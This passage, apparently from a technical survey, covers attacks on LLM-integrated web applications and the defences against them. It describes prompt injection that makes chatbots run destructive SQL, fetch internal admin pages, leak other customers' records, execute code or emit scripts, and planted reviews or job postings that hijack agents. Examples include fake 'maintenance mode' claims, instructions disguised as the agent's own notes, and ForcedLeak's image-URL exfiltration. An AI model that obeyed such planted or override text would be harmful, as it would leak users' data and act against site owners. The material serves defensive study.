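| Query checking | Yes | No | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | No | Yes | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading the user's data | No | Yes | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Second model as checker | No | No | About 0.4 seconds |

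To restrict the chatbot through database permissions, the developer gives it a second account that can only read. The rest of the site keeps the original account, since people still need to post jobs and edit their profiles. If the attacker then gets the model to write a deletion command, PostgreSQL rejects it, however persuasive the prompt was.

A read-only account can still read too much. If it may read the whole users table, it can read everyone's phone number. PostgreSQL can restrict an account to certain columns or rows, although Pedro and colleagues describe permissions as applying to whole tables. But to show each visitor only his own row, PostgreSQL needs trustworthy information about who is asking, which the job site's server doesn't supply.

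Query checking is a filter in the application that passes only SELECT statements to the database. It stopped the same attacks as permissions did. The filter has to analyze SQL in some depth, because in PostgreSQL a SELECT statement can call a function that changes data. The magazine article mentions reported cases in which attackers got around supposedly read-only tools. A mistake in the filter matters less if the database account is also read-only.

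Query rewriting deals with private records. The developer lists the sensitive tables and a condition for each, and a program then replaces every mention of such a table with a smaller version that contains only the permitted rows. When user 1 pretends to be user 2, the model still writes a query for user 2's email address. The program turns it into something like this:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 1) AS allowed WHERE user_id = 2`

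The inner part runs first and returns only the row of user 1. The outer part looks for user 2 in that row and finds nothing. The inner part uses the same condition as the prompt's instructions, but the application's code now adds it, using the ID from the login, so the attacker can't remove it by persuading the model.

The method works only if the developer's list is complete and the program recognises every way of referring to a table. It can also block legitimate questions. If a job seeker asks who posted a job, the answer is in the employer's row of the users table, but the condition hides that row. The developer would have to move the public details to a separate table or write a more complicated condition.

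Preloading avoids some queries. Before the first question, the server fetches the visitor's own records and puts them in the prompt, so the model can answer questions about his profile without querying the users table. This is practical only for small amounts of data, because longer prompts cost more and take longer to process, and each model has a maximum prompt length. Preloading also leaves the chatbot's access to the table in place, so the developer would have to remove that access as well for reliable protection.

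The second model, which Pedro and colleagues call an LLM guard, checks the results of a query before they reach the main model. It halts the process if it finds instructions hidden in stored records, such as job postings. It doesn't protect against the direct attacks, because it doesn't check the visitor's question and runs only after the database has executed the query.

With GPT-3.5, the guard detected 55% of 60 malicious records written by the analysts when it saw only the query results, 88% when it also saw the user's question, and 100% when it had to write a brief thought before deciding. GPT-4's detection rate instead fell from 98% to 93%. On a larger set of 1,120 malicious prompts, many of them generated by a model, the best GPT-3.5 version detected 99.55%, missing about five.

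These tests probably overstate how well the guard works. The analysts wrote their prompts to fool the chatbot, not the guard, so this is a fixed test of the kind Nasr and colleagues criticised. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, and the harmless results were synthetic. The guard is also by far the slowest of the defences, though a visitor would hardly notice the delay. In the preprint's tests on an online bookshop, it added 0.35 to 0.51 seconds to answers that took 1.6 to 5.2 seconds.

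All the attacks in the study failed against the combined defences. Permissions and rewriting together cover the five direct attacks, and neither depends on a model's judgement. The conference version also recommends a more drastic solution, not letting the model write SQL at all. The developer of the job site could write a fixed query for the best-paid jobs and have the model supply only the city and the number of results. Prepared statements would then work again, but the chatbot could answer only the kinds of questions the developer had foreseen.

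### Newer models and the same database account

In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models, without success. Simple messages telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably, which fits the general trend towards more resistant models.

The finding is narrow. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian were studying a chatbot that fetches web addresses, and they still plan to build a version of their test site for SQL injection. They mention the failed attempts in passing, without giving figures or listing the models, and they did not try to improve the prompts, which a motivated attacker would do.

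A newer model that resists injection may still reveal private data in response to an ordinary request. If the job site's owner keeps the default template and the unrestricted account, a visitor who asks for John Doe's phone number isn't overriding any instruction. The owner would have to test the model to know whether it will refuse.

*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent study of systems that query databases. A data agent, as the paper uses the term, plans an analysis, runs SQL queries and often Python code, and writes a report on the results. The study tested four open-source agents, three of which used DeepSeek-V3.2, and two commercial services, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. The attacker is either an employee who can question the agent or an outsider who supplies data. Neither can alter the model's weights, the system's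 code, its policies or the database software.

Wang and colleagues identified eight kinds of vulnerability and wrote 350 attacks before testing, which they didn't adjust to the results. Additional runs on other models brought the total to 3,075 tests. Each system had at least five of the eight vulnerabilities, and each vulnerability appeared in at least three systems. The DataInterpreter agent seemed least exposed, mainly because of its limitations, as it often failed to connect to the database. Guanaco and Tulu had looked safer than they were for a similar reason.

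One of the eight vulnerabilities is the job site's basic flaw, in which the agent uses a shared database account that can read more than most of its users are allowed to. An employee can therefore obtain restricted records by asking the agent for them. In Wang and colleagues' example, someone uses no trick and makes a routine-looking office request for a catalogue of all tax tables, with a few sample rows from each. The agent includes a table of taxpayers' personal details.

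Rules in the prompt can also fail without the attacker lying. In a long session, query results fill the limited amount of text that a model can process, and the rules have less and less influence. An attacker can ask many complicated but permitted questions and then repeat a request that the agent refused at the start. This worked on at least three of the six systems.

Two of the other vulnerabilities would remain even if the job site's chatbot had a read-only account. The first is that a user can request a query that requires too much computation. On a table of 30 million customers, a reasonable-sounding request to compare every customer with every similar customer could require hundreds of trillions of comparisons. The request breaks no access rules, but the query may exhaust the server's memory and make the site unavailable to others.

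The second concerns information that the attacker pieces together from several answers. Suppose an agent may reveal total tax payments but not individual ones. The attacker asks for the total over all regions, and then for the total over all regions except the North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's payment. A filter that examines each query separately would approve both. To catch the attack, the system would have to track what it has already told each user, or refuse totals that differ by too few people.

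These findings don't measure how often a stranger on a public website would succeed. Wang and colleagues based their attacks on the actual table and column names, which an outsider would have to discover first, and many of the attacks rely on planted data. The study does show that commercial products in 2026 still had the kind of problems found in 2023. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that translate questions into SQL, still lists SQL injection and prompt injection as threats and recommends read-only execution and checks on the finished query.

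Some current research nevertheless continues to put access rules in the prompt. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) gives each role $r$ a policy

$$\Pi_r \subseteq \mathcal{T} \times C \times O$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tables, $C$ the set of columns and $O$ the set of operations, such as reading or updating. A job seeker's policy might include reading the salary column of the job postings table, but not updating the phone number column of the users table. The model receives the question, the role and the policy as text, and must either write a query or refuse.

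Such a benchmark can measure whether a model understands a policy. That understanding is useful for giving honest users a clear refusal instead of a database error. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can enforce the policy against an attacker, who can add text to the same prompt. The policy also has no entry for rows, so it can permit or forbid reading email addresses in general, but it can't express the rule that user 1 may read only his own.

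## From a typed question to internal services, other customers' records and browsers

A chatbot can reach components other than the database on a visitor's behalf. Suppose the job site's owner adds a tool that reads employers' websites, so Alice can ask what a company makes before she applies. The model now writes web addresses as well as SQL, and the server requests whatever address the model writes. The server can contact machines on the owner's internal network that an attacker can't reach directly.

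### The path from text to sink

The application puts the visitor's text into a prompt, so the model's output depends on that text. The application then passes all or part of the output to a sink, which acts on it with the application's privileges. The sink might receive an address, an order number, a formula or the whole reply.

Programmers have long used taint analysis to find this kind of flaw, which researchers call a taint-style vulnerability. The analysis tool marks data from an untrusted source as tainted, follows it through the program and reports any path on which it reaches a sink without passing a check. In an ordinary web application, a typical source is a form field. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues) treats the model's output as the source, because developers often trust that output without checking it. The tool ignores calls to a model whose prompt is fixed in the code, since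 visitors can't influence them.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) collects 41 publicly recorded vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only if a model takes part. In 20 of them, the application ran code or a formula that the model had written. In seven it ran a query, as on the job site, and in another seven the model chose a tool or filled in its arguments. In four, the application displayed the model's output unsafely, and in three, a program parsed it unsafely.

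| Sink | What the model supplies | What can go wrong | A check that doesn't depend on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL fetcher | A web address | The server contacts an internal machine | Build the address from a validated identifier, or refuse internal destinations |
| Record lookup | An order or customer number | The visitor gets someone else's record | Search only the logged-in user's records |
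| Template engine | Text for a page or message | The server evaluates expressions in the text | Insert the text as a value into a fixed template |
| Code interpreter | A program or formula | The program does anything the server's account may do | Accept only arithmetic, or run the code in isolation |
| Browser page | The reply | A script runs in the reader's session | Display the reply as text, or remove active content |

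Even a tool that looks harmless can be a sink. PortSwigger gives the example of a tool that takes a file name, which an attacker may be able to replace with a path to files outside the intended folder. Its training material therefore tells testers to list everything the model can call, then try classic web attacks on each item.

### Reaching an internal service through TicketOracle

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian published an experiment on server-side request forgery in August 2026, using TicketOracle, their concert-ticket site. Its chat assistant has a single tool, which requests a given web address and returns the start of the response. The developers intended the tool for event pages, but it accepts any address.

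An administrative interface runs on the same machine as the assistant's tool. It lists users with their phone numbers and addresses, and it can create or delete users and events. An outsider can't reach it directly because it accepts requests only from that machine. The tool's requests get through because they come from that machine and the interface apparently requires no password.

The researchers tried four direct attacks, all typed into the chat box:

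- Port probing: the assistant contacts a numbered port on the machine, and its reply shows whether a program is listening there.
- Data leak: the assistant fetches the list of users and repeats it in the chat.
- State change: the assistant requests an address that deletes a user or an event, and reports the confirmation.
- Blind request: the assistant requests a similar deletion, but the response is empty, so the attacker can't see whether it worked.

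In the published example of a deletion, the attacker claimed that the site's engineers had put the assistant into a maintenance mode with full access. He then gave it the address to fetch. In April 2026, the researchers ran each attack ten times on each of seven models, with these numbers of successes:

| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
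| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

About half of the 280 attempts succeeded, but success rates varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 complied every time, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. The openly reported deletion worked every time on the other five models, two of which resisted most of the other attacks. Gemini 3 Pro carried out all ten of these deletions but none of the blind ones, even though the effect on the site is the same. The models' compliance therefore depended on more than how much harm a request would do.

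For the first three attacks, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant made the request and repeated the result in its reply. If the assistant had deleted a user without saying so, the researchers would have recorded a failure. For the blind attack, they checked a log on the server instead.

All ten attempts were in one conversation, so they weren't independent. Opus 4.6's refusals, for example, shrank from long explanations to almost single words. Even ten independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

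The test site was also easier to attack than many real sites. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately left out every safeguard, including the usual check for addresses that lead back to the server. A deletion needed only a GET request, the type a browser sends to load a page. Web developers are supposed to use GET only for reading. Both kinds of deletion would have failed on a site that followed this convention, because the assistant's tool can send only GET requests.

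In another respect, the test was lenient, because the researchers did not refine their messages. The results are good evidence that the choice of model matters a great deal on an unprotected site, but they don't show what success rate to expect on a real one.

### An allow-list in the prompt and one in the code

A second version of TicketOracle had a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted address patterns and event identifiers and told the model to refuse everything else. The stricter prompt stopped all four direct attacks on all seven models, including Llama 3.3.

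The list is part of the prompt, so the model has to apply it, although Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches a forbidden address before the model's reasoning can act on it. An instruction hidden in a concert review, falsely announcing that the list had been extended, bypassed it on Llama 3.3 in all ten attempts. They apparently didn't try the same announcement in the chat box, so it is unclear how well the list would stop a direct attacker who knew about it.

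They recommend moving the list into the application's code. TicketOracle's tool could accept an event identifier, check it and build the address itself. The model could then request information about any concert but couldn't control which machine the tool contacts.

The job site's tool would be harder to protect, because employers' websites can be hosted anywhere. Its code would have to work out which machine an address leads to, refuse internal ones, and repeat the check whenever a website redirects the request. Network rules that stop the server from contacting internal machines would help if that code had a bug.

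Like a URL fetcher, an XML parser can send such requests. XML, a structured document format, lets documents refer to outside files and addresses, and a carelessly configured parser will fetch them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also describe a chatbot that turns a visitor's wishes into XML for an older system. This scenario is hypothetical, unlike the order lookup they describe next to it.

### Looking up someone else's order

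In November 2025, the researcher Sumit Shah reported on a public chatbot that answered questions about orders. As Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian retell it, the chatbot took an order number from the customer's message and passed it to a function that fetched the matching record. Nothing checked whether the person asking had placed the order. A plain request for the contact details on an order returned another customer's email address. Further questions returned delivery addresses, and one message could cover several orders.

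Web developers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. In the traditional version, someone changes a number in a web address to open another person's document. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian call the message to the chatbot "prompt injection", although the model did what the developer built it to do.

Each order number was a fixed prefix followed by six digits, so there were at most a million, and the chatbot had no rate limit. A script that tried one number every five seconds would try them all in about two months, or sooner if it asked for several at a time. If the shop numbered its orders in sequence, an attacker could place one order and count down from its number.

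The lookup function has to get the customer's identity from the server's login session and search only that customer's orders. A shop that lets people buy without an account has no login to check, so it needs some other proof, such as a code sent to the customer's email address. A more cautious model wouldn't be enough, because although it might refuse someone who asked about hundreds of orders, a single question from a stranger looks just like one from the customer.

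The security company Tenable (2026) reported a similar flaw in Yuma AI's Chat AI, a chatbot that several online shops use. Anyone could see a customer's purchases and shipping address without logging in, by giving either an order number or an email address. Lookup by email is arguably worse, because an attacker can use it to find out where a particular person lives. Tenable's advisory lists no known solution.

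Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* describes a tester who tried repeatedly to get a client's public chatbot to break its rules, without success. The chatbot then offered to fetch the first 100 entries of a table. When he accepted, it returned 100 rows of sensitive customer data. The chatbot was offline before the end of the working day. The firm doesn't name the client, so outsiders can't check the story, but it is a good warning about tests that count only successful injections, since this chatbot would have passed such a test.

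### Running code that the model wrote

*Generative AI Models*, a 2024 guide for industry and authorities, gives the example of a web application that solves maths problems. The model writes a short program for each problem, and the application runs it and returns the result. A visitor who gets the model to write a different program can, for instance, encrypt the database or read its contents. This is remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine. A flaw of this kind in LangChain's component for solving maths problems became public in 2023.

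Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for such flaws systematically. Their tool, LLMSmith, looks for chains of function calls that lead from a function available to users to one that executes code. They then tried to exploit these chains with prompts. The first version of the paper reported 13 vulnerabilities in six frameworks, 12 of which allowed remote code execution, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023). Of the 51 applications they tested, 17 were vulnerable. The total later rose to 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received identifiers in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities.

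A different group, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), later adapted fuzzing to agents in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*. Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically varied inputs and watching for something to go wrong. Their fuzzer, AgentFuzz, had a model write plausible requests for each tool that led to a dangerous function. It then kept the requests that came closest to that function and rewrote them until one reached it.

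Researchers tested AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents that offer a web service, all running on GPT-4o. It found 34 vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all were exploitable. They needed prompt-injection techniques for only 14 of the vulnerabilities. In five cases they also had to break out of a restricted environment for running code.

One flaw was in a tool that checked permissions before searching documents. If the search text contained a certain keyword, the tool ran whatever followed it as Python code. The attacker only had to ask for a permission-checked search and include the keyword and code in the search text. The model chose the tool whose name matched the request and passed the text to it.

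Another flaw involved a template engine, which fills gaps in a prepared text and evaluates expressions inside special brackets. The application used the model's reply as the template itself, so the engine evaluated any such expression in the reply, and an expression could run commands on the server. If the application had inserted the reply into a fixed template, the engine would have treated the same characters as ordinary text.

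### How common these flaws are

On the same 20 agents, LLMSmith found only ten of the vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms, so its early counts of suspicious call chains are a poor guide to real flaws, though the researchers had confirmed the published flaws separately. AgentFuzz raised no false alarms and reportedly found 97% of the known vulnerabilities, but it had discovered nearly all of those itself. When the researchers examined 83 other places in the code that AgentFuzz had marked as safe, they found one more vulnerability, which suggests it missed roughly ten.

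TaintP2X covered far more software, scanning 4,772 open-source repositories and finding 101 suspicious paths in 75 of them. Of these paths, 74 ended in running code or commands, 15 in reading or writing files, nine in network requests, two in sending email and one in an SQL query. Developers had confirmed seven of the flaws and fixed five by the time the paper appeared in 2026.

Suspicious paths therefore appeared in under 2% of repositories, while 14 of 20 agents had confirmed flaws. Much of the difference probably comes from the samples. AgentFuzz tested well-known agents with many powerful tools, while a broad collection from GitHub is likely to include many small projects whose model output never reaches a dangerous function. TaintP2X also found only 27 of 35 known vulnerabilities in a separate test. AgentFuzz found seven of those, partly because it couldn't get many of the applications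 to run. Each paper reports that its own tool did best on flaws its authors had assembled.

About half of the 41 vulnerabilities that Ma and colleagues collected are rated "critical", the highest severity level. The share is smaller among the ordinary vulnerabilities they used for comparison, but the paper's abstract and main text give different figures for the gap. The many cases of code execution presumably account for much of the high share.

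The usual precaution is to run such code in a container, an environment separated from the rest of the server. According to the AgentFuzz study, an attacker can still get whatever the container holds, which often includes the owner's key for the model provider. Some developers also isolated the tool that runs code but left a dangerous function in the part of the application that parses the model's replies. It is safer to avoid the general-purpose function. A calculator, for example, can use a library that only evaluates arithmetic.

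Code execution could also bypass the job site's database protections. In 2024, JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* reported that a prompt could run code through Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into SQL. A read-only database account limits what a query can do, but not what code on the web server can do, and that code may be able to use the more powerful account that the rest of the site relies on.

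Repairing these flaws without breaking the application can be difficult. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of AI coding agent and model on such repairs, and the success rate was on average 10.8% lower than for ordinary flaws. Most of the patches either blocked the attack or kept the feature working, but not both.

### Whose browser runs the script

When a page displays a model's reply as HTML, the reader's browser runs any script in the reply. In Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes asking DeepSeek's chatbot in 2024 for a list of example scripts used in cross-site scripting. One of the examples ran in his browser, although he hadn't typed any script himself. A script on that page could read his session token, which was enough to take over the account.

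The account was his own, though, and someone who types a message and gets a script back has attacked only himself. He could have run the same script with his browser's developer tools. Security researchers call this self-XSS, and many don't regard it as a vulnerability. To harm anyone else, an attacker needs a way to get his text into another person's session.

Rehberger found one in the chatbot's upload feature. He wrote a text file that contained the script, encoded to hide it from simple filters, and an instruction telling the model to decode it and print only the result. Anyone who uploaded this file for analysis would have run the script in their own session. His demonstration only displayed the token, and an attacker would have added a step to send it elsewhere. DeepSeek fixed the flaw about a day after he reported it.

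Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe the case as a prompt typed into the chat, leaving out the file, which was the only way the attack could reach another person. They classify it as reflected cross-site scripting, in which the victim usually clicks a prepared link that sends the attacker's text to the site, and the site returns it as part of the page. An attacker wouldn't need the file if a chatbot accepted questions through a link, but Rehberger doesn't report such a route.

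Eurostar's chatbot also displayed model output as HTML. hapticpaper (2026), summarising the original report, describes the consequences as mostly self-XSS. A second flaw can extend such an attack to other users. *How I Made an AI Steal Session Tokens for Me* (ferreiraklet) describes how a researcher combined a display flaw in an unnamed company's assistant with a missing ownership check in a separate service. Together they let him take over the accounts of other customers, who only had to open the chat and ask an ordinary question. The security firm Quarkslab describes another attack chain, which began with an application that trusted its model and led from a low-privileged account to an administrator's.

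Even when a script runs, people may dispute that it is a flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) records cross-site scripting in DeepSeek's models up to V3.1, but notes that some third parties consider the behaviour intended. The script runs on a separate domain whose name suggests that DeepSeek set it up for running HTML from the chat. Browsers keep the stored data of different domains apart, so a script there shouldn't be able to read the token that Rehberger found. GCVE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-26210* (2025), is marked as disputed but includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that rates the technical impact as "total".

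### Leaks that did not need the model

Ma and colleagues started with 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and the 41 that require a model are 1.4% of that total. The total includes general machine-learning software unrelated to language models. Among the 116 vulnerabilities in software built around a language model, those 41 make up about 35%. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly found that security advisories for such software mostly concern established weaknesses, such as code injection and unsafe loading of stored data.

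McHire is a chatbot platform that 90% of McDonald's franchisees use to recruit staff. According to AI Magazine (2025), two researchers first tried prompt injection on its chatbot, without success. *Would you like an IDOR with that?* (ian.sh) explains that they then logged in to an administration page with "123456" as both username and password. They also found an internal interface that returned any applicant's contact details and chats without checking who was asking. The platform held about 64 million applications.

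SRLabs reviewed another organisation's public assistant and found the server's address in the page's code. The server was running in debug mode, a developer setting that reveals internal information. An interface-only attacker could have done the same without sending the model a message.

Conversations are records too and need the same ownership checks as orders. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) reports that a researcher received $10,000 for finding a bug that exposed other people's private prompts and the chatbot's responses.

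By contrast, Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, says he used prompt injection to obtain other ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI accepted the report, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000, and the reporting platform lists the flaw as fixed. The details come from Uzonyi, who also describes how hard it is to tell leaked data from invented data. A model can make up a name, an address and a medical history that look real. The owner of a chatbot can check for a real leak in testing by creating two accounts, storing a unique made-up record in one and asking for it from the other.

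## Text the attacker leaves for other users

An attacker on the job site can put an instruction for the model in a job description without using the chatbot himself. The chatbot then reads the instruction when Alice asks a question. This is stored injection, the form of indirect prompt injection in which the application saves the attacker's text.

Alice didn't write the malicious instruction, so filtering her messages wouldn't catch it and blocking her account wouldn't stop the attack. The chatbot carries out the instruction with its own database privileges, or with Alice's if the application limits it to what she may do. That limit protects less here than it does against a direct attack. With query rewriting, an attacker who types into the chat box can retrieve only his own records, but an instruction that runs in Alice's session can retrieve hers.

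The posting may sit in the database for weeks before anyone asks a question that retrieves it. The reply then goes to Alice, so the attacker may never see it. If he has access to the chatbot, he can test the posting beforehand by asking the question himself.

### A false answer and a changed email address

Pedro and colleagues tested two stored attacks on their job site with GPT-3.5. One was meant to make the model give users a false answer. They wrote a job description that began with the name of LangChain's answer field. In it, they told the model to ignore its instructions and stated that there were no job postings. When a user asked for the descriptions of all postings, the model wrote an ordinary query and the database returned them all, including the planted one. LangChain then called the model again to complete the answer, and the model told the user that there were no postings.

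The attack worked in all 30 runs on the chatbot that makes one query per question, and in 60% of runs on the SQL agent. In the failed runs, the agent left the planted posting out of its answer or just listed it with the others.

This attack involves only the query the user wanted, so neither a read-only database account nor query rewriting prevents it. Of the four defences in the preprint, only a second model that inspects query results stopped it.

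The other attack replaces a user's email address with the attacker's, so that the attacker can take over the account. It needs several queries, so it can't work on the one-query chatbot. The attacker writes the planted description to look like the agent's own working notes, including a final answer, so that the user's question seems already answered. He can't know what that question will be, so he leaves the invented answer blank. He then adds a new question to make the agent change John Doe's email address, answer the original question again and leave the planted posting out of the reply.

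When a user asked for the job descriptions, the agent read them, updated John Doe's record, read the descriptions again and gave a normal-looking answer. The attack succeeded in all 30 runs. Any user's question about job descriptions can trigger the update, so John Doe doesn't need to be online. The attacker doesn't need to see the chatbot's reply, because he can check whether the update worked by requesting a password reset and looking in his own inbox. A read-only account would have blocked the update.

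Both success rates depend on the chatbot retrieving the planted posting, which was easy because the test site had only a few postings. The agent's query fetched at most ten descriptions, so on a site with thousands of postings it might well miss the planted one. Alice's question about the best-paid jobs in London wouldn't have triggered either attack, because the resulting query reads titles, salaries and locations but no descriptions. An attacker might get around that by advertising a very high salary and putting his text in the title.

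The false answer also worked on every other model Pedro and colleagues could test it on. The email attack worked fully on Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2 it changed the address, but the model then mentioned the change in its answer or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers attribute these problems to the models' trouble with complicated instructions, not to any detection of the attack.

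The preprint is inconsistent about GPT-4. According to its text, the attack that failed there was the one in which a user claims to be someone else, but the table of results marks the email attack instead. The table is probably right, since the next sentence in the text describes a changed email address. The same wrong label also appears later, where the preprint lists the stored attacks that the researchers repeated on an online bookshop. (Those attacks worked too, through a product review.)

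### The planted concert review

TicketOracle, the concert-ticket site that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, also stores text from visitors. The researchers planted a review that contained praise for a concert, followed by an instruction for the assistant to fetch a page from the internal administrative interface. A user later asked what people were saying about the concert.

With the original system prompt, the attack worked in six of ten attempts on Llama 3.3 and five of ten on GPT-oss. The stricter prompt, which listed permitted addresses, reduced the number of successes to zero on GPT-oss but raised it to ten on Llama 3.3. The other five models never followed the attacker's instructions under either prompt.

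The experiment can't show that the stricter prompt made Llama 3.3 less safe, because the researchers also changed the review, adding the false announcement that the list had been extended. Llama 3.3 may have responded to the announcement and not to the prompt. Even if the ten attempts had been independent, which they weren't, a gap as large as the one between six and ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

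A model's response to direct attacks poorly predicted its response to planted text. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 carried out nearly all the direct requests on the unprotected site, but neither ever followed the planted review. This may be because their training gives less authority to tool results than to user messages. The attacks were also worded differently, so the comparison can't show whether this is the cause.

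In the published example, the assistant gives other people's addresses and phone numbers to the user who asked about the concert. That is a serious leak, but the attacker gets nothing from it unless he asks the question himself. A planted instruction to delete an event would serve him better, since he wouldn't need to see the reply.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's prompt

Many chatbots use text from the website they run on. Of the 17 chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, 15 have a scraper, a program that collects the visible text of the site's pages. The plugin typically splits this text into chunks, finds those that best match a visitor's question and adds them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The scrapers remove the page's formatting and don't distinguish between sources of text, so a customer's review is stored in the same way as the shop's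 product description.

Seven of the 15 plugins insert the retrieved text as a system message, four as an assistant message and three as a user message. Only one uses the tool role, which the instruction hierarchy ranks lowest. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers had to infer the role by questioning the chatbot. On the seven plugins that use the system role, an attacker can get his text inserted as a system message by writing a review, without forging a request.

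A site owner who notices a strange answer may not be able to find the review that caused it, because only two of the affected plugins show in their dashboards which text the chatbot retrieved.

To see how many real shops were exposed, the researchers randomly chose 100 that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Customers could submit reviews or comments at 41 of them, and 36 of those shops displayed the submissions on product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots about existing reviews, for example why a particular customer had complained about a product, without planting anything themselves. Thirteen of the chatbots gave details that came from a review.

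Of the sampled shops, 13% already fed customers' text to the model. The true share may be higher, because the researchers asked at most five questions per chatbot and some chatbots refused to discuss customers. An attack could still fail, because a shop may check reviews before publishing them and the model may ignore an instruction that gets through.

### Where the retrieved text goes

Kaya and colleagues measured that second step on their water-bottle chatbot. They played a rival company that wants the chatbot to advertise its brand, and added a comment to a product page. The comment began with the product's name so that the chatbot would retrieve it, and then changed the conditions for using the web-search tool. They counted an attack as successful if, when a user asked about the product, the chatbot searched for the rival brand and included links from the results in its reply.

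They varied where the retrieved text went and whether tags around it marked it as data. These are the average numbers of successes in ten runs:

| Where the application puts the retrieved text | Lax prompt | Hardened prompt | Lax prompt, tagged text | Hardened prompt, tagged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| In a separate system message | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
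| In an assistant message | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| In a user message | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| In a tool message | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The row for the separate system message again covers only the five OpenAI models. On those five alone, the tool message did better in every column, with averages between 0 and 0.8.

The tool role was the safest choice overall, and on some models it mattered more than the averages show. With the lax prompt and no tags, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted comment in nine of ten runs when the comment was at the end of the system prompt, but in only one of ten when it was a tool result. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following whatever the system prompt contains, including text that doesn't belong there.

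Tags helped on the OpenAI models, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro, under the hardened prompt with the tool role, they raised the number of successful attacks from three to seven out of ten. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, would class tags as annotation, meaning a request that the model respect a boundary while it can still see the attacker's text. They contrast this with enforcement, such as removing the text before the model sees it or rejecting a forbidden action afterwards.

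With the hardened prompt, the tool role and no tags, eight of the 11 models never followed the comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in three of ten attempts. The risk is greater than that rate suggests, because the attack is tried again whenever a visitor's question retrieves the planted comment. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success among ten such visitors is about 97%. Limits on messages per account don't slow the attack, because other people send the messages.

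Removing the text is more reliable where the chatbot can do without it. Kaya and colleagues built UGCBuster, which uses a language model to find the user-written parts of a page from clues such as usernames and dates. On ten real shops, it found the right parts with one false alarm, at about five cents per page. A shop could then keep reviews out of the chatbot's knowledge and lose little. The job site can't do the same with job descriptions, because users come to read them.

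The researchers also reported the risk from scraped text to the makers of the two most popular plugins. Neither had acted on it when the paper appeared.

### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, the security firm Noma published an attack that would send stolen data to the attacker. It targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. Companies can put a Salesforce form called Web-to-Lead on their public websites, and each entry becomes a sales lead in the customer database. An outsider can fill in the form without a login or access to the agent.

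The planted text went into the form's description field, which accepts about 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Noma published its report on 25 September with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and Nytro reproduces it in *ForcedLeak* (2025). The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) gives the same score and states that Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July.

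The text did nothing until an employee asked the agent about that lead. Willison reproduces it in *ForcedLeak* as a short list of questions. The first two were harmless, one of them about mixing colours. The third asked for the email addresses of the company's leads, and the last asked the agent to end its reply with an image whose web address contained the answer. To display the image, the employee's browser would have requested it from that web address, sending the leads' email addresses to whoever controlled the server without the employee clicking on anything.

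Salesforce had guarded against this with a content security policy, which tells the browser which domains a page may load material from. The attack got past it through an expired domain that the policy still allowed and that an outsider could register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce has since secured the domain again and enforces a list of trusted addresses. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

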